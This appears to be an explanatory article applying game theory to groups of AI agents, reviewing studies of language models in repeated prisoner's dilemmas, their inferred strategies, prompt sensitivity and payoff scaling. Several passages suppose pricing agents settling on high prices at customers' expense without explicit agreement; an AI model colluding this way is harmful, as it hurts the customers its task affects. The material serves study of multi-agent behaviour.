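# Game Theory as a Tool for Interpreting Groups of AI Agents

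## What a game-theoretic model of AI agents consists of

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. It began with parlour games, the subject of a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. He and Oskar Morgenstern developed it into a general theory of economic behaviour in their 1944 book. Researchers now also apply it to groups of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal that somebody gave it or trained it on, such as a program that sets prices for a shop or a language model that negotiates with a supplier.

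Game theory may help to explain how AI agents behave together, which testing each agent alone can miss. Two pricing agents that each behave sensibly on their own can end up in a price war, or at high prices that neither owner asked for, and inspecting either one will not show which. A game-theoretic model specifies what each agent can do, what it stands to gain and what it knows. The modeller then works out which combinations of behaviour are stable. The mathematics is mostly old and well established. With AI agents, the difficulty tends to be in specifying the inputs, especially what each agent stands to gain.

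### Players, actions, payoffs, information and strategies

The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts work on language-model agents by players, strategies, payoffs and information. The players are the agents whose choices the model covers. An action is something a player can do at one moment, such as charging a price of 4 or 5.

A payoff is the number that the model assigns to an outcome for one player. It describes what the player's choices favour and implies nothing about what a program feels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* cautions that only the order of a player's payoffs matters in a single round without chance, so payoffs of 3 and 5 are equivalent to payoffs of 3 and 500. Their sizes also matter when the player has to average over chance outcomes or add up rounds. The article also cautions that different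 players' payoffs have no common scale, so an agent that gets 5 is not necessarily better off than one that gets 3.

A player's information is what it knows when it chooses, which can include the rules, the other players' payoffs and the moves so far. Game theorists treat two moves as simultaneous when neither player can see the other's move before choosing, even if one agent answers earlier.

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after every possible history. "Charge 5" is only an action, while "Charge 5 until the other shop undercuts me, then match its price for a week" is closer to a strategy, but it doesn't specify what to do after the week.

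### The prisoner's dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates most of the ideas needed here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners under questioning. Each player either cooperates or defects without first seeing the other's choice. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) both test language models on the game with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In each cell below, agent A's payoff comes first.

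| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. To work this out, A needs to know its own payoffs but nothing about B's character, intelligence or plans.

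The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If A alone switched to cooperation, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. Two defectors would both gain by switching together, but a Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable changes that one player makes by itself.

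### Games with several equilibria

Many games have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each do best to hunt whatever the other hunts. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, though that leaves both players worse off. The payoff table does not determine which equilibrium two real players will reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection. The outcome has to depend on something outside the table, such as past experience, talk beforehand, or even the names of the options, which the economist Thomas Schelling thought could draw players to the same choice. Names are a particular worry with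 language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about cooperation and defection. For this reason, Affonso labelled the options with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, and drew a new pair at random for each trial.

Other games have no equilibrium if each player must choose a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin. A wins 1 from B if the sides match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Whatever sides they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If both show heads with probability one half, each has an expected payoff of 0, and neither can improve on that by changing only its own probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed. Mixed strategies also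 add an equilibrium to the stag hunt. If each hunter goes for the stag with probability one half, stag and hare both yield an expected payoff of 1, so neither hunter has a reason to change.

### Repeated play and the grim strategy

Agents in a market meet repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish what the other did in earlier rounds. If the game ends after each round with a stopping probability *w*, the players can expect 1/*w* rounds on average, counting the present one. When *w* is 0.1, for example, they can expect ten. The chance of continuing, 1 − *w*, plays the same mathematical role as a discount factor, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one.

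The simplest strategy that uses the threat of future punishment is called "grim". A player using it cooperates until the first defection, then defects forever. In comments on Flood's report of the RAND experiment, Nash described this strategy and noted that it forms an equilibrium.

Whether grim can sustain cooperation is a matter of arithmetic. Let B play grim, and let A consider its options at the start of some round in which nobody has yet defected. If A cooperates throughout, it gets 3 in each of an expected 1/*w* rounds, or 3/*w* in all. If A defects now, it gets 5 in this round. B then defects for good, and the best A can do in return is to defect as well, for 1 a round over the 1/*w* − 1 further rounds it can expect. Cooperation is at least as good when

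3/*w* ≥ 5 + (1/*w* − 1).

The right-hand side equals 4 + 1/*w*. Subtracting 1/*w* from both sides leaves 2/*w* ≥ 4, so *w* can be at most 0.5. The expected future is the same in every later round, so the comparison is too, and A gains nothing by waiting to defect.

At *w* = 0.1, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.5, both are worth 6. At 0.8, where the players can expect only 1.25 rounds, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so the threat no longer deters defection. The limit on *w* equals the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection (3 − 1) divided by the gap between the temptation payoff and the payoff for mutual defection (5 − 1), which gives 0.5. A larger temptation lowers this limit, so cooperation then requires more expected rounds.

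B would also have reason to carry out Grim's threat. After a defection, both players defect forever. Each then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so neither gains by cooperating while the other defects. Some other equilibria depend on threats that a player would be worse off carrying out.

A grim player may never have occasion to punish anyone. Two grim players will cooperate with each other in every round, and so will two agents that cooperate unconditionally, so the two pairs leave identical records. Yet a newcomer could exploit the unconditional cooperators indefinitely, while it could exploit the grim players for only one round. Even a log of a thousand cooperative rounds contains no information about this difference, because it lies in off-path behaviour, which is what a strategy would do in situations that never came up in the observed play.

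### A known last round

If both players instead know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, nothing follows round ten, so the argument for a single round applies and both defect. In round nine, both can see that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now. Cooperating would not change that, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect throughout the game.

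The argument is most secure for round ten. As Pal and colleagues stress, defection is best there whatever the other player does, so A needs no beliefs about B. For earlier rounds, A has to expect B to reason the same way, and to expect B to expect this of A, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odder requirement, that after eight rounds of mutual cooperation A must still believe B will defect at the next opportunity. Relaxing these assumptions slightly can restore cooperation. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that if a player sees some chance that its opponent plays tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end.

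People do not play as backward induction predicts, and the language models that Affonso tested differed from one another. He had 25 models play ten-round games and told them the number of rounds in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano came close to the prediction, cooperating less than 2.7% of the time in every round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine and never in round ten, which looks more like the pattern that Kreps and colleagues described. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. The larger models played only one trial against each opponent in each game, so their percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 57% and 0% in round ten is too large for that imprecision to explain.

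### What the folk theorem establishes

When a repeated game has no known end, backward induction has no last round to start from, and there can be far more equilibria. By the folk theorem, if the players give the future enough weight, any feasible pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the 3-0-5-1 game that minimum is 1 per round, since a player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

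Steady cooperation, which gives each agent 3 per round, is therefore an equilibrium when *w* is small. So is taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 each. Another is an unequal arrangement in which both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 4 and B 1.5, but B does better to accept this if refusing would lead to permanent defection. Defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at any value of *w*.

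The theorem describes which arrangements self-interested players could sustain once they had reached them. People sometimes cite it as a prediction that players will cooperate or that sellers will collude, but it doesn't cover how players would reach an arrangement or which of the many possible ones they would settle into. A regulator who wants to know whether two pricing agents will collude learns only that they could, even without an explicit agreement.

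### How a language-model agent is run

Game theory takes the player as given, but when the player is a language model, it has to be defined carefully. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, stores its state, processes its answers and calls it again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so its only record of earlier rounds is the text that the harness has put into the latest prompt.

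In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the harness writes a prompt with the rules, some history of play and a question. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software draws from them according to a setting called temperature. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely text, while at 1.0 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. The harness then reads a letter out of the answer, records it as the move, works out the points and writes the next prompt. Pal and colleagues used a temperature of zero for four of their five models, and Affonso used 1.0 for all of his. An agent that cooperates in 60% of trials may therefore appear to play a mixed strategy, when the figure partly reflects the temperature, or an average over opponents that the agent treated quite differently.

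Researchers also choose how much of the game's history each agent sees. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues showed each model only the previous round, while Affonso showed the whole game so far. One round is enough to play grim, because an agent's own defection in the previous round shows that the punishment has begun, but a rule such as "forgive after three quiet rounds" requires a longer history.

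The amount of history a model is given can affect its choices in ways that no strategic reason explains. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the length of the history from 0 to 80 and had models answer without reasoning first. Meta's Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated almost always in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the history length. In another of the four games, it cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with a history length of one, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. *The Memory Curse* attributes this instability to the missing reasoning step and finds that the instability depends heavily on the random seed. A change in the model's goals is an implausible explanation for these figures. The player is the model together with its deployment, meaning everything around the model that shapes its choices: the prompt, the memory, the data shown and the form of output. Changing the deployment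 may therefore create a new player for the purposes of the theory.

### Where an agent's payoffs come from

An economist modelling a firm can usually start with profit as the payoff. There are at least three candidates for an AI agent's payoffs: those stated in its prompt, the reward used in its training, and those inferred from its behaviour.

The prompt is the easiest to read. Pal and colleagues listed the points for each outcome and told the model that its final reward was the total it accumulated, but did not tell it to get as many points as possible. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" and kept the points for each outcome the same, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched from mostly cooperating to almost always defecting.

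Permanent defection and grim are both equilibria of the repeated game, so the added sentence may have changed what the models expected of the other player without changing their aims. Its effect therefore doesn't establish that the points had never been these models' payoffs. The effect of a different addition, "Be a saint", is better evidence for that. It led four of the five models to cooperate whatever the other player had done. Anyone who counts only points should defect against such an opponent, so expectations can't make unconditional cooperation the best reply to itself.

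Cooperation in a known last round is informative for the same reason, because defection is the dominant strategy there. When Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in round ten, either its choices favour something besides its own points or it is failing to pick the option that serves it best. Affonso leans towards the first explanation because the model's written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even at the end of the game, but he grants that his design cannot rule out the second.

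Training is the other case where someone specifies the numbers. A program that learns to set prices by trial and error gets a reward after each step, calculated by a formula the designer chooses. Hao and colleagues describe two ways of altering this reward. The first, reward shaping, adds a term γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ scores how promising a situation is, *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a contribution fixed by the starting point, so they can speed up learning without changing which strategy is best. The reward in the code can therefore differ from the payoff in the model without affecting the best strategy. The second, a penalty, subtracts λΨ, where Ψ measures some unwanted behaviour and λ sets how heavily it is penalised. This can turn one game into another.

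In the 3-0-5-1 game, the effect of fining defection depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of 2.5 points, defecting yields 2.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against a defector. Cooperating yields 3 and 0 respectively, so it dominates. With a fine of only 1.5 points, defecting yields 3.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, so each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. The game then has two equilibria in which one agent exploits the other's cooperation, so the smaller fine creates a new problem of equilibrium selection.

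The remaining way to assign payoffs is to infer them from behaviour, which economists call revealed preference. Researchers can fit payoffs statistically to recorded play, or have whole agents play one another many times and tabulate the average results. The inference always depends on an assumption about how well the agent reasons and what it expects from others, so a researcher who assumes flawless reasoning will mistake every error for a preference.

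An agent's training objective, the goal in its prompt and the preferences implied by its behaviour need not agree. Training happens before deployment, on other tasks, and gives the model dispositions that need not amount to a wish for more reward. The prompt comes later, and its instructions compete with those dispositions. For example, a shopkeeper may instruct a pricing agent to maximise profit, while the developer may have trained the underlying model to give answers that people rate as fair and helpful. The agent's actual prices may fit neither aim exactly. A payoff table for such an agent means little unless the modeller says which of the three it represents.

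### Interpreting, predicting and guaranteeing

How much a model relies on its payoffs depends on what the model is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes game theory that advises a rational player from game theory that describes what players actually do. For someone observing a group of AI agents, it helps to distinguish claims that interpret play already observed, claims that predict new play, and claims that support a guarantee.

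Interpretation is the least demanding use of a model. The analyst has a record of behavior and looks for payoffs and strategies that would explain it. Often many different combinations do. A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation fit grim trigger, tit for tat and unconditional cooperation equally well. If the record fits none of the usual strategies, the analyst can adjust the payoffs, the information or the solution concept until the model fits. An interpretation can still be illuminating, because it shows which further observation would separate the candidates. For example, after a single defection, grim trigger would stop cooperating for good, while unconditional cooperation would continue.

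To predict how agents will play, a model must specify their payoffs and strategies before the new play is observed. With this aim, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Some agents appeared to recognise and favour copies of themselves, but controlled experiments showed that cooperation depended on how closely an agent believed the other player's choices tracked its own. Agents cooperated just as much with strangers whose choices were as closely correlated with theirs. Both explanations fit how agents treat copies, but they predict different behaviour towards strangers, so play with strangers can test which is right.

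Predictions about AI agents also become outdated in a way that predictions about people seldom do. Affonso measured cooperation at 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, both small models from the same company. A firm that replaced one with the other would have to measure cooperation again.

A guarantee has to cover everything the agents might do within stated limits, including things nobody has yet seen them do. Its strength depends on the game-theoretic idea behind it. Dominance gives the firmest support, because it holds whatever the other agents choose. A Nash equilibrium gives less. Hao and colleagues define an agent's deviation gain as the most it could add to its reward by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, and in an equilibrium this gain is zero for every agent. Two grim players at *w* = 0.1 meet this condition comfortably, since each collects 30 by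 cooperating and would get only 14 by defecting. But the gain is also zero for two agents that defect forever and collect 10 each, and for sellers who have settled on high prices at their customers' expense, if punishment keeps those prices in place. A zero deviation gain therefore shows only that no agent can profit by changing its behaviour alone. The arrangement may still be a bad one, and two agents might profit by leaving it together.

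Every such guarantee also depends on the payoffs. The fine of 2.5 points makes cooperation dominant only if it applies to every defection, including undetected ones, and only if the agent, once deployed, chooses whatever earns it more points. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in a known last round more often than it defected, so a guarantee of defection based on the table of points alone would usually have been wrong.

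## Five language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two grim players produce the same record of play as two unconditional cooperators, so telling the pairs apart requires knowing what they would do in situations that never arose. In January 2026, Pal and colleagues, including Martin Nowak and Christian Hilbe, who have long studied the evolution of cooperation, tested five language models this way. They described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and recorded what it chose next. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, all released between May 2024 and August 2025.

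### A strategy in five numbers

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. Five probabilities define it: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pal and colleagues called the two options L and R, with L as cooperation, and never mentioned prisoners. They asked each model to choose 50 times in each of the five situations, using the 3-0-5-1 payoffs. The table shows how often each model cooperated. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows what an agent that always defects would earn per round against that model in a very long game.

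| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After the other exploited it | After it exploited the other | After both defected | Closest named strategy | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | 3.0 |
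| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit for tat | 2.7 |

The models differ mainly in how they respond to a defection. GPT-4o plays grim. Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver, which defects once after the other player exploits it and then cooperates again, even if the other player has kept defecting. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a more suspicious version of win-stay, lose-shift that often keeps defecting. The standard version repeats its last action if that earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1, so two such players who have both defected return to cooperation together. Llama comes close to generous tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives some defections at random.

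Counting cooperative moves would have missed all of this, because all 15 pairings cooperated in every round when Pal and colleagues had the models play one another in games of "at least 10 rounds". Yet a new player that always defects would earn three times as much from Claude Sonnet 4 as from GPT-4o, and Claude would average only half a point per round against that player.

The method assumes that a model responds to a description of past play as it would after actually playing those rounds. The games between models did not test this assumption, because no model defected and the situations in which the strategies differ never arose. The answers also depend on how many past rounds the prompt describes. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, which requires 21 questions. When both players had cooperated in the first of those rounds and the other player had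 exploited Llama in the second, Llama cooperated 38 times in 50. It had cooperated 13 times when the prompt described only the round in which it was exploited.

### Partners, rivals and the price of forgiving

Writing a strategy as five numbers makes it possible to calculate its properties. Pal and colleagues first checked whether two copies of each strategy form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent does better against the strategy than its own copy does. There are infinitely many possible opponents, but by a known theorem it is enough to test the 32 that, in each of the five situations, either always cooperate or always defect.

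A strategy is a "partner" if two copies of it form an equilibrium and cooperate fully with each other. It is a "rival" if it never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. Most memory-one strategies are neither. Always defecting is a rival, since nobody can exploit it. In an infinitely repeated game, grim is both, because the one round in which an opponent exploits it doesn't affect the long-run average payoff.

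In the endless game, all five models' strategies were partners. When the game had a 0.01 chance of ending after each round, for an average of 100 rounds, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still equilibria.

If B plays Forgiver and A always defects, B cooperates in the first round and A gets 5. B then punishes A by defecting, so A gets 1. After this round of mutual defection, B cooperates again and A gets another 5. A's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, the same as A would get by cooperating, so A has no reason to defect in an endless game.

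If the game can end after any round, A benefits from receiving the 5 before the 1. With *w* = 0.01, A expects 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 5.99 from the first two rounds. It reaches the third round with probability 0.99², or 0.9801, and is then back where it began. Its expected total *V* therefore satisfies

*V* = 5.99 + 0.9801*V*,

so *V* = 5.99/0.0199, or about 301. Steady cooperation is worth 3/0.01 = 300. A does slightly better by defecting, so Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium.

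The same is true at every stopping probability above zero. By defecting, A gains 2 extra points now and loses 2 points in the next round, if there is one. A's total gain is always between 1 and 2 points, however long the game. At *w* = 0.01, this adds a third of one per cent to A's expected total, which an agent could easily overlook. At *w* = 0.5, A expects 7.33 instead of 6, a much stronger temptation. B loses far more than A gains. At *w* = 0.01, B's expected total falls from 300 to about 50. The equilibrium test measures the temptation to exploit a strategy but not the harm the exploitation does.

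Pal and colleagues also ran 15 tournaments among the inferred strategies, one for each version of the experiment without a competitive or cooperative instruction. Claude's strategy came first in 12. The other four strategies nearly always cooperate if the opponent does, so these wins don't show that forgiving is safe. In the original version, GPT-5 finished ahead of Claude with a combined score of 14.9793 to 14.9792, so the ranking there means very little.

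### Changing the game

Pal and colleagues also changed the game to test the theory's predictions. In theory, cooperation should fall as the stopping probability rises and as the gain from defecting rises. To test the second prediction, they used payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 10 + *x* for exploiting the other player and *x* for mutual defection. With these payoffs, a player always gains *x* in the current round by defecting. They also told the models in one treatment that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and in another that it would last only one.

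| Model | Stopping probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 | *x* rises from 0 to 10 | Known tenth and last round | Defections in 50 one-round games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver throughout | Forgiver until *x* = 10 | Cooperated | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less | Cooperated less | Cooperated | 42 |
| GPT-4o | Changed irregularly | Moved to grim | Cooperated | 50 |
| GPT-5 | Cooperated less | Cooperated less | Defected | 50 |
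| Llama 3.3 70B | Grim throughout | Changed irregularly | Cooperated | 0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted most in the way theory predicts. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times in 50 at *w* = 0.01 and 9 times in 50 at *w* = 0.5. Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round as *w* rose, but the size of the drop is unclear because two of the paper's tables give different cooperation rates at *w* = 0.5, 10 in 50 and 46%. Neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four stopping probabilities, however.

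Llama did the reverse. It switched to grim whenever the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, regardless of its value. Grim is an equilibrium in this game for any *w* up to 0.5, so Llama played an equilibrium at all four values without adapting to any of them.

Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in the payoff experiment. A player who defects against Forgiver gains *x* now and loses 10 − *x* in the next round, so the punishment is too weak to deter defection once *x* exceeds 5. Claude still played Forgiver at 6, 7, 8 and 9. At *x* = 10, mutual defection pays as much as mutual cooperation, so players gain nothing by establishing cooperation. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama nevertheless cooperated in all 50 first rounds, while Gemini cooperated in 14 and GPT-5 in 8.

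In the games with a known end, only GPT-5 defected in the last round and no model defected earlier, so none of them carried backward induction through to the first round. GPT-5's play was a good reply to these opponents, which cooperated until provoked. Claude and GPT-4o are harder to explain, because both always defected when the prompt described a single round but cooperated in round ten, where defection is best for the same reason. They may have failed to infer that the two choices are alike, or nine rounds of cooperation may have changed their preferences. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it had only one game per pairing and no written explanations.

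### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The instruction to maximise points, which made three of the models defect, was one of nine sentences that Pal and colleagues tried. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", four models almost always defected and Llama played grim. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five defected. These are sensible readings of the instructions, but two agents that both try to outscore each other avoid being beaten and get only about 1 point per round, when they could have had 3.

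Friendlier sentences instead risked leaving the models open to exploitation. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" made Claude and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally, so a defector could score 5 points against them in every round. The sentence rules out exploiting others but doesn't cover how to respond to being exploited. "Think about fair outcomes" mostly produced versions of Forgiver, although Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 cases even after being exploited.

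The direction of most of these changes is easy to guess, which makes the theory useful for choosing instructions but limits what anyone can conclude about a model from one prompt. Even "Play like a pro", which favours neither cooperation nor defection, moved Claude from Forgiver towards win-stay, lose-shift and Llama from generous tit for tat to grim.

### Recognising strategies from play

Observers of deployed agents often have only a record of play and can't ask the agents hypothetical questions. They can partly make up for this by having an agent play against a program that defects at a chosen moment. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Playing repeated games with large language models* with models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their program defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it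 again. Changing the option labels, their order, the currency or the cover story made little difference.

GPT-4's reaction looks like the grim strategy, but it depended on how the prompt described other players' behavior. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. These results describe an older model, and newer ones can behave differently. For example, GPT-4 also defected in every round if the prompt mentioned even a tiny stopping probability, whereas GPT-4o and the other models tested by Pal and colleagues kept cooperating.

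Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that assigns each record of play to a known strategy. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) simulated games using four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Some of the games contained 5% random errors. A neural network that reads moves in sequence identified the strategy in about 94% of these noisy games. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1% for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common label was always cooperate, at 31.7%.

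The 94% applies only to players that follow one of the four rules. Grim and Forgiver are not among these rules, so the classifier could not have found the strategies that Pal and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Records of steady cooperation fit several rules, so Huynh and colleagues added a step that assigns every label consistent with the moves. This makes the percentages even harder to interpret as shares of distinct strategies.

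Several of the same researchers returned to the problem with newer models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) separated records that matched a rule exactly from those that only resembled one. Most games matched none of the four rules. Of the records labelled tit for tat, 94.6% broke every rule and got the label only because it was the closest fit. For win-stay, lose-shift, the figure was 97.1%. A label such as "tit for tat" is therefore poor evidence of how one of these agents would respond to a defection that the record doesn't contain.

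### Payoff size and language

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to test an unambiguous prediction. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how good each option is relative to the others, so an agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should play the same way. The researchers stated the payoffs as penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation and multiplied them by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played copies of itself, for 10,000 ten-round games in all.

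All five models changed their behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rate of each across the ten factors.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary sizes. The other models' behavior changed in different ways, so an average over all five hides much of the effect. For anyone modeling Grok with game theory, the units of the payoffs would matter more than most of the factors the theory treats as important. Results from a test with payoffs in cents might not hold in a deployment with payoffs in thousands of dollars.

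The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt. For each model, it was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one, and for four of the five models the most sensitive language was English. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions are not faithful translations. They list penalties but then ask the model to maximise a reward. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have made a similar mistake, trying to increase its penalties when given a Vietnamese prompt and small payoffs. An analyst who inferred preferences from those games would wrongly conclude that the model preferred larger penalties.

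Han and colleagues also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, at both small and large penalties. The study doesn't establish why. In an interrogation story like the one used here, a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks to the police, so the models may have taken the word to mean talking, which counts as defection in this game.

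### Strategies that models write in advance

A model can also write out a complete strategy before the game starts, which lets researchers inspect its off-path behaviour. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used this method in *Not a Monolith* to compare models from four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary English. A single outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, then turned all of them into code. In earlier studies each model had coded its own strategies, so a badly programmed strategy could be mistaken for an aggressive one.

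He then simulated evolution in a population of 12 agents, four of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and their copies replaced others until all 12 had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive agents would take over in a third of runs. They took over in 9% of 500 runs with DeepSeek's strategies, 8% with GLM's, 2% with Kimi's and 1% with Qwen's.

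Qwen's figure was low even though its aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone. Its other strategies almost never cooperated with them in return, so the aggressive strategies earned about 1 point per round while the others earned 3 from one another. DeepSeek's more moderate aggressive strategies cooperated about 28% of the time with cooperative opponents, earned 2.1 points per round, and spread more easily than Qwen's.

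The ranking changed when each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Aggressive takeovers rose to 44% with Qwen's strategies, 42% with DeepSeek's and 28% with Kimi's. Strategies that punish every defection harshly keep aggressors out, but they probably also treat accidental defections as deliberate. The figures with errors are more relevant to operators whose agents sometimes misread a message or fail to carry out an action.

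Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory matters more than the country, since the average takeover rate was 5.0% both for the Chinese models and for four Western ones in earlier work. That work used different code converters, so the match may be partly luck. His study includes only one model per laboratory, so it can't distinguish differences between laboratories from differences between models. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that the model is the better unit of comparison, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the same company and respond to defection very differently.

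### Do the models just recognise a textbook game?

The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 come from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Few games have been written about more, and a language model has probably read thousands of pages that recommend tit for tat or explain the grim strategy. It could recognise the game and repeat the recommended strategy without reasoning from the payoffs. Its answers would then be a poor guide to what it does when the same incentives arise in another setting, such as a dispute over delivery times.

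Neutral wording deals with part of this objection. Pal and colleagues used L and R, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used blue and yellow and left out the name of the game for the same reason. This removes the moral associations of "cooperate" and the most obvious cue to which game it is, but a model can still recognise the game from the four payoffs and the repeated rounds. *The Memory Curse* reports that Llama 4 Scout brought up tit for tat in its reasoning when shown a long history of play in another well-known game, the traveller's dilemma.

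Neutral labels can also affect choices. In the prompts of Pal and colleagues, L always meant cooperation and always came first. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed only the order in which the prompt listed the two actions. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. These are small models, and GPT-4 had remained unforgiving after a similar change, so the five larger models may be less sensitive. Repeating their 50 trials with the letters reversed would test this. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for making such checks routine, and includes prisoner's dilemma experiments that vary the framing of the instructions and the format of the memory across four models.

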